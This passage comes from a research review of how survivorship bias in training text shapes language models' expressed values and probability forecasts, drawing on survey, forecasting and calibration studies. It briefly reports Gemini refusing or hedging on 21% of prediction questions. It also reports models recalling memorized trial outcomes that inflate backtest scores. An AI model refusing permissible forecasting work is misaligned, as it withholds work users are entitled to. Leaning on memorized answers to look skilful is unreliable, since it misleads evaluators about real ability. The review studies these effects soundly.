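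Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. They used 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. The answers of a model made by Anthropic were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. But its answers could still differ widely from those of Americans. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

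Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, found a similar pattern in psychological tests. The models' answers most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The more a society differed culturally from these, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70).

Durmus and colleagues thought the likely causes were English training text and feedback from mostly North American raters, but their study couldn't separate the two.

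### Current models

Newer models' survey answers still lean toward those of the United States. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports how far models' answers were from those of six countries when the prompt didn't mention a country. GPT-5's answers were at a distance of 87 from the United States and 187 from India, the next closest. DeepSeek-V3.1's were 52 from the United States and 258 from China, the furthest of the six, although a Chinese company developed the model.

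Many Americans don't share these values, though, so calling them American is misleading. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and chose among several answers to each, most of which the researchers had selected to express different values. For example, one answer to a grieving person might appeal to religious faith, while another might avoid it. People's choices varied widely within every country.

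The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy, and away from tradition and security. The range of their answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. The study measured what people want to read from a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe, but it's hard to see why that difference would make 21 models so alike.

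Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models had failed to learn the other values. When they sampled four separate answers to a request, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When they asked for four answers "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. They conclude that models have learned about a range of values but express only some of them by default. Enough traditional text must have survived for the models to imitate it, so missing text can't fully explain why they rarely express traditional values by default.

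Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four recent models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages and for 13 combinations of language and country. With each model's answer in English as the baseline, they measured how much closer other prompts brought it to the local population's answers. Negative numbers mean the answer moved further away.

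| | Local language only | User's country stated | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so most of the distance remained even with the best prompts. But each model gave only one answer per question and prompt, and one answer can't match a population whose members disagree. In the example about scientists, the best possible single answer has a distance of 0.27. The improvements are therefore more informative than the remaining distances. They were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and small on democracy and trust in institutions. Gemini's result leaves out the 21% of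 prediction questions that it refused to answer or hedged on.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had nine older open models answer questions as people from 2,420 groups in 59 countries. The models were more accurate for richer and more technologically advanced countries. The differences were modest, with a standard deviation across countries of about 3% to 5% of a model's average accuracy.

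### Post-training

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from the English corpora used to train three open models and used other language models to classify them by political leaning. The pretraining corpora contained 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and two post-training datasets contained 4.5 and 6.3.

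They also compared the stances in the text with the models' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation between a model and its training data was 0.88. The correlation between the base version of OLMo 3 and its main corpus was already 0.92, so post-training can't be the only source of that model's opinions.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only eight issues and the pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The ratios alone don't show survivorship bias either, because English text comes from many countries and nobody has counted how many of its potential authors lean left.

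Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it is a better way to isolate the effect of post-training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three such pairs on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew survey. In one task, the models answered many times as individual Americans, and in the other they estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, where lower is better. Treating every answer as equally likely would score 0.582.

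| | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, post-trained | Estimates, base | Estimates, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Post-training made the models much worse at imitating a varied population, but slightly or substantially better at describing one. As with causes of death, the post-trained models contained more information about public opinion than their individual answers suggested. Those answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base models' answers.

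The base models didn't imitate especially well. By another measure, which ignores the order of the answers, they did better than giving every answer the same probability in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Missing text could explain their failures, but so could the difficulty of getting a base model to play a part.

Post-training can also change which side a model takes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same three-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model separately on two sets of example answers. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points. The pretraining text was the same, so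 it can't explain the difference.

Even a small imbalance in such examples can have a large effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They trained three base models on examples in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the total, in steps of 10%. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models' answers were more lopsided than the examples. Having a model reason before answering removed most of this amplification.

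Such a preference can be hard to remove. Further training on balanced example answers restored the balance, but training on balanced pairs of preferred and rejected answers left most of the original preference in place. A developer who corrected a skew only with such pairs might therefore see little change. However, the examples in this experiment directly answered survey questions, which ordinary web text about politics rarely does, so a skew in pretraining text might have a weaker effect.

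Other evidence suggests that post-training has less effect on which countries' opinions a model resembles. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training and were surprised to find no strong effect. Jian and colleagues found that training on preferences from people or a model didn't systematically improve accuracy across countries or make it more even between them.

### Multiple choice and unstable answers

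A survey can also measure a model's habits in answering multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues first had to teach their base models to reply with an option's number. Models may also favor an option because of its position, as in the tests of text about AI. A model that favored first options would look conservative if the first option were the conservative one.

This doesn't explain away the main results. Grief-Albert and colleagues had the models answer in their own words and used another model to sort the answers, and the base models still had the advantage. The 21 models in the five-country study also wrote freely, and their answers varied less than the people's.

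Unstable answers are a more serious problem for claims about base models. Ceron and colleagues asked models about each of 239 policy statements in 72 ways, asking 30 times each way, and found that base models' stances were often weak. Pythia had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes research in which rewording questions and answers significantly changed models' responses, in ways that resemble biases in human surveys.

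The opinions a model expresses also depend on the subject. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, which was liberal on average, expressed conservative views on religion. A single label such as "liberal" or "Western" can hide large differences like this.

### Prompts in other languages

Asking a model a question in another language usually doesn't bring its answer closer to the values of that language's speakers. We would expect it to if models learned each population's values from text in its language. The Anthropic model in the 2023 study still resembled Americans when it answered in Russian, and in the table of recent models, using the local language alone made three of the four slightly worse. *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined which position models treat as politically neutral in 16 languages. It found no significant correlation between that position and speakers' values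 on any of 11 topics, though a test with so few languages could easily miss one.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) argues that if a model answered Danish prompts with American values, the likely source would be English post-training. But English also dominates pretraining, so such answers could come from either stage.

The language of a question clearly affects a model's answers about governments. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine people who didn't know which answer was which judged the Chinese one more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%.

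These findings are compatible, because the text in a language isn't a fair sample of what its speakers think. Censors remove criticism of the Chinese government, and newspapers print state-scripted articles. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from web crawls, for long passages that matched text from such articles or from an official news app. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official sites would leave most of them in the corpus.

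To test whether this text affects beliefs, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its corpus, on one of three sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random web pages. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, while the one trained on random pages answered that it was.

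This is some of the best evidence that selected text can change a model's political answers. But the experiment measured only the effect of adding text that the state had promoted. It couldn't measure the effect of missing criticism, because nobody can add back what people never dared to publish. The random web pages used for comparison had also passed through censorship, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained on uncensored Chinese text would answer.

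The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, each with a language spoken mostly in that country, and found that where the press was less free, models were more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, but researchers could repeat the training experiment for other countries with the 118 million state media articles collected in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

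Training a model on more text in a language can make it more accurate about the people who speak that language. Jian and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 that were trained further on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish text, and found that this accuracy improved by uneven amounts.

### Three ways to lose a value

Suppose 30% of people hold a view, but each writes only a third as much as everyone else. Their share of new text is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. If censorship or filtering then keeps their text at half the rate of other text, their share falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.7), or 6.7%. And if people who don't hold the view write four descriptions of it for every surviving text by someone who does, they write 80% of the training texts about it.

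Models may match the views of older Americans and people in poorer countries badly partly because many of them write little, but the surveys don't measure how much anyone writes. To add the views of people who write little to a corpus, developers would have to ask them.

Quality filters remove some authors' writing more than others', and governments can do this deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, says that Russian web text on some topics mostly reflects one state-endorsed view because the law suppresses the alternatives. The model's developers therefore filtered Russian text by topic, which reduces the propaganda but doesn't recover the missing views.

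When a group's values survive mainly in outsiders' descriptions, the lack of the group's own account is harder to notice, because a corpus may still mention the group often. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, found evidence that four models from 2023 can portray groups as outsiders imagine them. Their studies involved 3,200 people, some of whom answered questions as members of a group while others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then asked the models to answer as members and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

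A model asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision began, "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances". People with impaired vision have opinions about immigration that aren't about their eyesight. On questions about life as a member of the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people.

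The count was highest for White people, at 23 of 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so text that calls someone White often comes from other people. Replacing labels such as "Black man" with typical names often brought the answers closer to the group's own. This supports their explanation, since authors' names appear with their own writing more often than labels do.

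The Anthropic model in the 2023 study was similarly wrong about Russians. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave a probability of 73.9% to "morally unacceptable", an answer that only about 31% of Russians chose.

Such caricatures may also come from post-training, which all these models had been through. In the matched pairs, post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70%. Researchers could repeat Wang and colleagues' study with matched pairs. If the base models also resembled outsiders, the corpus would be a more likely source than post-training.

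### What a model should represent

A corpus that represented everyone perfectly would still contain prejudice, because people are prejudiced. Santurkar and colleagues give racist views as an example of opinions that a model shouldn't match, and warn developers against treating the paper's alignment score as a target to maximize.

Correcting this bias would mean choosing a population and a date, then giving each view as much weight in the model's answers as it has among those people. Matching today's population this way makes sense for simulating a survey, but it would produce strange behavior in ordinary conversation. About 31% of Americans say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, so a model that matched them would randomly give this answer to about 31% of the people who asked.

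A model represents a range of views if it can explain each one well or adapt to users who hold it. To learn a view, the model needs enough good text about it, however few people hold it. Post-training also has to preserve it. If people can choose only among similar answers, a model can't learn from their choices that they disagree. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected 233,319 comparisons between model answers generated to differ from one another. In their experiments, training on these answers helped models learn traditional as well as secular values.

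Someone still has to decide which views belong in the range. Ceron and colleagues reject equal balance as a goal because giving every opinion the same opportunity could mean including defenses of Nazism.

A third aim is for models to endorse values that people would accept after careful thought, even if many don't hold them now. A gap between a model's values and the public's may then be an improvement. Human rights are a common candidate for such values. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compares models' survey answers with both human rights principles and Western values, since agreement with one doesn't guarantee agreement with the other. Counting documents or people can't settle which values are right, so the correction has to come from explicit principles and the training that applies them.

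The people who write a model's principles and rate its answers are also a selected group, so developers may mistake the opinions of people like themselves for considered values. Anthropic's 2023 model learned partly from principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but its human feedback came mainly from North Americans.

These aims conflict less if a model can describe a view accurately without endorsing it. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated Americans' answers about economics better than any of the six open models, and doing so didn't require it to share their opinions. But missing text makes all three aims harder to meet, because a model can't fairly evaluate the reasons for a view if it was trained only on opponents' accounts of them.

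## Whether models' probability forecasts lean towards success

The simplest prediction about survivorship bias is that models should overestimate the chance of success if failures are missing from their training text. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* predicts this for science, and the same reasoning applies to exams, diets and business plans. Forecasts are a good test of this prediction because a set of forecasts can be checked against known outcomes, while people can argue about which values a model should have.

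The prediction that models' forecasts lean towards success has little support so far. Many models seem to favor success in invented situations, but in two tests against real outcomes, they underestimated the probability of success. Both findings are less clear than they look, partly because the questions in such tests were also selected.

### Asking about success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models from eight developers on 60 invented situations from areas such as study, business and health. In separate prompts, each model gave the probability that a person would, for example, pass an exam and the probability that the person would not. These should add up to 100%. The test's main score, called skew, measures how far they miss, in percentage points:

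skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the 16 models, 14 were optimistic, with average skews from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7 Flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. The skew was zero when the prompt stated the true rate, such as a school's 25% acceptance rate, so it arises only when a model has to work out the probability itself.

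The labels are misleading, though, because the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats success and failure the same way. In Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its skew is 70 − 85 = −15, so it counts as pessimistic, although its probability of success is more than four times its probability of failure.

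| Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | −15 |
| 70% | 30% | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | +20 |

Skew measures whether a model's forecasts of success and failure are consistent with each other. A model that gave every startup a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would have zero skew, even though it would be wildly optimistic. This test can't show whether a model's forecasts are wrong, because the situations are invented and have no outcomes.

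Cho and Koshiyama also report the two halves of the score for some models, which are more informative. GPT-5.4 mini had one of the highest skews, +13.1. It gave success an average probability of 57.3% and failure 55.8%. Scaled to add up to 100%, these give success 50.7%, which is hardly a lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 43.4% and 48.9%, or 47% for success after scaling. GPT-5.4 mini seems to overestimate the probability of whatever event the question mentions, good or bad, while Sonnet seems to underestimate it, especially when the event is good.

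The sign of the skew also depends on the task. In a pilot with seven models and ten situations, all seven skewed positive when they rated the importance of opportunities and risks, but six skewed negative when they rated how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting. A general belief that things turn out well should have produced more consistent results.

### Forecasts of cancer trials

A test against real outcomes avoids these problems. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four recent models the designs of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials that began after 2015. Phase 3 trials are the large studies that usually come last before a drug's approval. The models estimated the chance that each trial would be completed instead of stopping early. The actual completion rate was 75.4%.

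| | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.101 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.223 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.129 |
| Always forecasting 75.4% | 75.4% | 0.185 |

All four models were too pessimistic, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Claude had the lowest average forecast but the best Brier score, because it was the best at telling the two kinds of trial apart. DeepSeek answered 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and did worse than a constant forecast.

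Cho and Koshiyama tested earlier versions of these models, and most had positive skews, including +10.0 for GPT-5.4 and +10.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The comparison is loose because the versions differ, but it suggests that a positive skew is a poor predictor of whether a model's forecasts will be too high.

A completed trial may find that the drug doesn't work, and most trials that stop early do so for reasons other than a lack of benefit. Among the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset, the reason given was a lack of benefit for 15.7% and trouble finding patients for 28.1%. The missing null results discussed earlier would make a model overestimate the chance that a drug works, even if it underestimated the chance that a trial finishes.

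The 75.4% also comes from a selected group, because Fezzi used only trials with posted results. This excludes all trials withdrawn before enrolling anyone, and trials that stopped and never reported results. If many trials disappeared this way, the models' lower forecasts might be more accurate for cancer trials in general than for this sample. One comparison suggests that the effect is small. Fezzi also collected a second group of 136 more recent trials without requiring posted results, and 74% of them were completed. But this group also leaves out withdrawn trials and differs from the main one in other ways.

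### Outcomes that leak into the test

A model may also do well on past events because it has information about how they turned out. Fezzi found two such leaks in the cancer trials. The first was in the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, which is low if the trial stopped early. The median was 296 patients for completed trials and 96 for stopped ones. A standard statistical model trained on older trials got most of its apparent skill from this number. Without it, the model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a completed trial above a stopped one) fell from 0.72 to 0.56, and guessing would score 0.5. The language models' AUCs fell by only 0.02 to 0.05.

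The second leak came from the models' own training. Fezzi showed the models trial designs without the title, registry number or enrollment, and asked whether they recognized each trial. Claude gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. A model couldn't guess such a number from a design. Using only trials with recent results didn't help, since Claude also identified 66% of those with results posted in 2025 or later.

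Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out how much a partial memory improves a score. They model the forecast as a blend of what the model would say honestly and the outcome Y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × Y

Suppose a model would give an event a 60% chance without any memory of the outcome, and the event happened. The squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. If memory of the outcome has a weight w of one half, the forecast rises to 80% and the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.04. Even a partial memory of the outcome can therefore make a forecaster look much better than it is.

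If w is the same for every trial, the formula also implies that accurate memories multiply the gap between the average forecast and the true rate by 1 − w. They can therefore hide optimism or pessimism, but they can't create it. With w at one half, Claude's forecasts, which were about 10 points too low on average, would have been about 19 points too low without the memories.

Zhang and Stadie's formula leaves out inaccurate memories, which could explain part of the models' pessimism. All four models recalled too many trials as terminated. Of the trials that Claude recalled as terminated, 30% had actually been completed, and for DeepSeek the figure was 53%. Perhaps a trial that ends early attracts more attention than one that proceeds uneventfully, which would skew the text towards failure. Fezzi didn't test this explanation.

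The models did much worse on the 136 later trials, whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended in December 2025. Without enrollment figures, Claude's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.72, and GPT-5.5's from 0.84 to 0.65. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because Zhang and Stadie show that such before-and-after comparisons are unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after each model's training data ended, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, probably because a model's general knowledge of the world gets out of date.

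Zhang and Stadie therefore recommend bringing in outside information, such as a second model that can't have seen the outcomes. Fezzi compared Claude with GPT-5.5 in this way. Claude's training data ended about six months later than GPT-5.5's, so only Claude could have seen the outcomes of 93 trials. If memory explained Claude's advantage, its lead should have been largest on those trials, but its AUC was only 0.01 higher than GPT-5.5's there. It was 0.24 higher on 43 trials whose outcomes neither model could have seen, though the 0.24 figure is very uncertain because only 9 of those trials stopped early.

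### A benchmark where half the hypotheses are true

Models' forecasts have also been too pessimistic in biology. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark of about 96,000 hypotheses from three fields. Each hypothesis states that a drug changes a gene's activity in a type of cancer cell, that cancer cells need a particular gene to grow, or that a genetic variant influences a trait. A model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that a further experiment, whose result it can't see, supports the hypothesis.

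GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were far too low. Their Brier scores were 0.29 and 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

If models had absorbed the idea that most experiments succeed, they should have erred in the other direction, by overestimating the chance of success. The result also contrasts with the earlier finding that models almost never propose a null hypothesis. The ideas a model suggests may reveal little about the probability it would give that they are right.

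However, Igoe and colleagues balanced EDB-Bio so that half its hypotheses are true. In the drug data, about 9% of measurements show a significant change, and even fewer show one in a particular direction. In the essential-gene data, cancer cells depend on the gene in 9.7% of cases. The test would penalize a model that started from a low probability based on these rates.

The odds formula from the first section shows how severe the penalty can be. Raising the share of true hypotheses from 9% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 10. If a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated for the original data gives some hypotheses a 30% chance, their odds are 0.43 in that data and 4.3 in the balanced test, where 81% of them would be true. The forecaster would look too pessimistic by 51 percentage points without having made any mistake.

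The differences between the fields fit this explanation. The average gap between Claude Opus 5's probabilities and the actual frequencies was 33 points for drugs and 31 for essential genes, but only 8 for genetic variants. GPT-5.6 Sol's gaps were 33, 27 and 18 points. The data on variants comes from a catalog of published associations, which contains few negative results. Both models were therefore best calibrated in the one field where positive results dominate the record. They may have learned how often each kind of hypothesis is true, or at least how often it is reported as true.

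That still doesn't show that the models' probabilities would be accurate for a real laboratory. Scientists don't test genes and drugs at random, so the hypotheses they choose may succeed well over 9% of the time. To find out whether the models are too pessimistic, someone would have to compare their forecasts with the results of a representative sample of the hypotheses that laboratories have tested.

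### Training on outcomes

Igoe and colleagues corrected the models' calibration by training on outcomes. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and trained it on examples from all three fields. They rewarded each forecast with 1 minus its squared error, which is highest on average when the model states its actual probability estimate. They called the trained version Ibis0.

They also tried Platt scaling, a correction that takes much less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its answers afterwards. A formula with two parameters is fitted to forecasts with known outcomes, then used to stretch and shift the other forecasts.

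| Brier score | As given | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before training | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ibis0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 31 points to 3. It also improved how well the model ranked hypotheses, which rescaling can't change. But for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rescaling alone comfortably beat the constant forecast. Their original forecasts contained useful information about which hypotheses were likelier, but were based on the wrong overall rate for this test.

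Telling the models to assume a 50% rate improved their calibration slightly but made their rankings worse. Rescaling also worked on the cancer trials, where it raised each model's average forecast to about 75% and cut DeepSeek's Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148.

The outcomes a model sees in such training affect what it learns. In another experiment, Igoe and colleagues trained a version of the model on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in ranking. They suggest that balancing the data may explain this. Every field had a 50% success rate, so a model could be better calibrated in a new field just by having learned that half of all hypotheses are true.

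Outside the benchmark, a model trained to expect 50% of hypotheses to be true would be much too optimistic where only 9% are. Training on outcomes removes a model's bias only if the outcomes come from the population the model will later forecast. Otherwise, it can replace the bias of one selected sample with that of another.

### Test questions that survived

A benchmark's makers can report that they balanced it, but other tests have selection biases that nobody intended. Waiting to see whether new forecasts come true takes months or years, so researchers often have a model write questions from old news articles about events after the tested model's training data ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that this method favors events that happened, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen.

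One question in a dataset built this way was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. The answer was yes, but nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgment subjective.

The wording of a question can give away its answer. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the dataset, without giving it any news. It still answered over 80% of the later yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, which people wrote before the outcomes were known, it answered only 55% and 59% correctly.

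Failed companies disappear from these tests in the same way. Suppose a company closes in early 2025. In 2024, someone might reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. But newspapers have little reason to write about a closed company's revenue, so a question writer who works from the news of late 2025 probably won't ask about it. As in the trading tests on surviving stocks, ignoring the possibility of bankruptcy doesn't hurt a forecaster's score.

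This can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose that 100 companies each announce a new product, and that 20 launch it and 80 cancel it. Newspapers cover 80% of the launches and 5% of the cancellations, so there are 16 articles about launches and 4 about cancellations. A researcher turns each article into a question about whether the company will launch the product, and the answer is yes for 16 of the 20 questions.

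| Brier score | On the 20 questions | On all 100 products |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 20% | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Always forecasts 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

This test makes an accurate forecaster look far too pessimistic and one who believes the news look well calibrated. A language model with the bias that the survivorship hypothesis predicts would therefore score better than a model without it. Developers who trained a model on such questions would make it more optimistic.

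When people write questions in advance, the timing of the answers can also affect which questions enter a dataset. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, considers questions about whether something will happen before a deadline. These questions can be settled early only if the event happens. A dataset of settled questions collected before the deadline therefore contains only events that happened, so even a perfect forecaster seems to have given probabilities that were too low.

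Lehmann measured this on Metaculus with forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 had deadlines that were still in the future, but including them raised the measured rate of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The effect can be larger elsewhere. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset for testing language models, and at least 10% in another, had been settled early. A model with access to a dataset's collection date could answer those questions correctly without forecasting.

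Early answers can make success look more or less common, depending on the question. A question about whether a company will launch a product by 2030 can be answered early only if the company launches it, while a question about whether the company will still exist in 2030 can be answered early only if the company fails.

The cancer trials are more like the second kind. Fezzi's data can include a trial that began in 2020 and stopped in 2022, but not one that began in 2020 and is still treating patients. This may partly explain why only 75.4% of the trials that began after 2015 were completed, compared with 84.2% of earlier trials. If so, the final completion rate for the newer trials will be higher, and the models' forecasts were even more pessimistic than they appear.

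### How much of the error comes from the corpus

Cho and Koshiyama also compared the skew of 11 base models with that of the assistants made from them. The table shows six of the pairs.

| Skew | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

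Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness, which can make a model overconfident, while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness. They haven't tested this explanation.

The base models leaned in different directions, which is evidence against the idea that missing failures give every model the same lean. Six of the 11 had a positive skew and five a negative one, with an average of −1.5. The skew was −12.4 for the smallest Qwen3 base model and +16.1 for the largest, although developers usually train the models in a family on similar text. Across 17 post-trained models, the average skew varied by less than two points between the six languages.

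This is evidence against a strong and uniform effect of the corpus on skew, but it is much weaker evidence about optimism, given what skew measures. The Llama-3.1 base models also failed to give a usable answer about 40% of the time, and Mistral's almost 90% of the time.

Post-training can distort a model's probabilities even when all the feedback is truthful. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a common way of learning from comparisons, in which a judge sees two possible outcomes and picks the one closer to what happened. The Bradley-Terry method then adjusts the model's probabilities p so that p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)) matches the probability that the judge picks outcome i over outcome j.

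However, an outcome can win comparisons without ever happening. Suppose a ball always lands at either 1 meter or 3 meters, with equal probability. The answer "2 meters" beats "3 meters" when the ball lands at 1 meter, because it is closer, and beats "1 meter" when the ball lands at 3 meters. Each of the three answers wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, so the method gives each a probability of one-third, even though the ball never lands at 2 meters.

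Shi and colleagues found the same effect in a small language model that predicted what would happen when a robot arm pushed a block. The model was accurate until Bradley-Terry training moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of its probability to outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. In the main experiment this exaggerated the risk of accidents, so a fixed safety limit blocked pushes that were safe. A method that used the same comparisons but accounted for the judge's rule moved at most 1.4 points. The study covered one simulated task, and developers usually train assistants on comparisons between answers, not outcomes. But the result shows that a model can become too pessimistic without any fault in its corpus.

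Nobody can yet trace the direction of a model's error to missing failures, because there are too many other possible causes. The tests so far were also unlikely to detect an effect of survivorship, because they covered subjects where the true rates are published. Many papers discuss how often cancer trials stop early, and biologists publish large datasets in which most measurements show no effect. A model that has read the true rate may not need to rely on the stories. Survivorship should distort forecasts most where failures leave no account and nobody publishes the rate, as with abandoned software projects or small businesses in countries with poor records. In those cases, researchers also have the most trouble obtaining the outcomes they need to check a forecast.

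## Estimating what is missing and correcting for it

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have not seen, and historians estimate how many books have been lost. Researchers have recently applied some of their methods to web crawls. Each method uses other information, such as a list, a second sample or a survival rate, in place of the missing text, and fails when that information is wrong.

### Comparing the survivors with a complete list

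The simplest method is to find a list of everything that existed before the selection, like the registers of deaths and of TESS experiments. In *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) used Victorian press directories as such lists for British newspapers and compared them with an early digitized collection. Publishers and advertisers had used these directories, which recorded each paper's price, location and politics.

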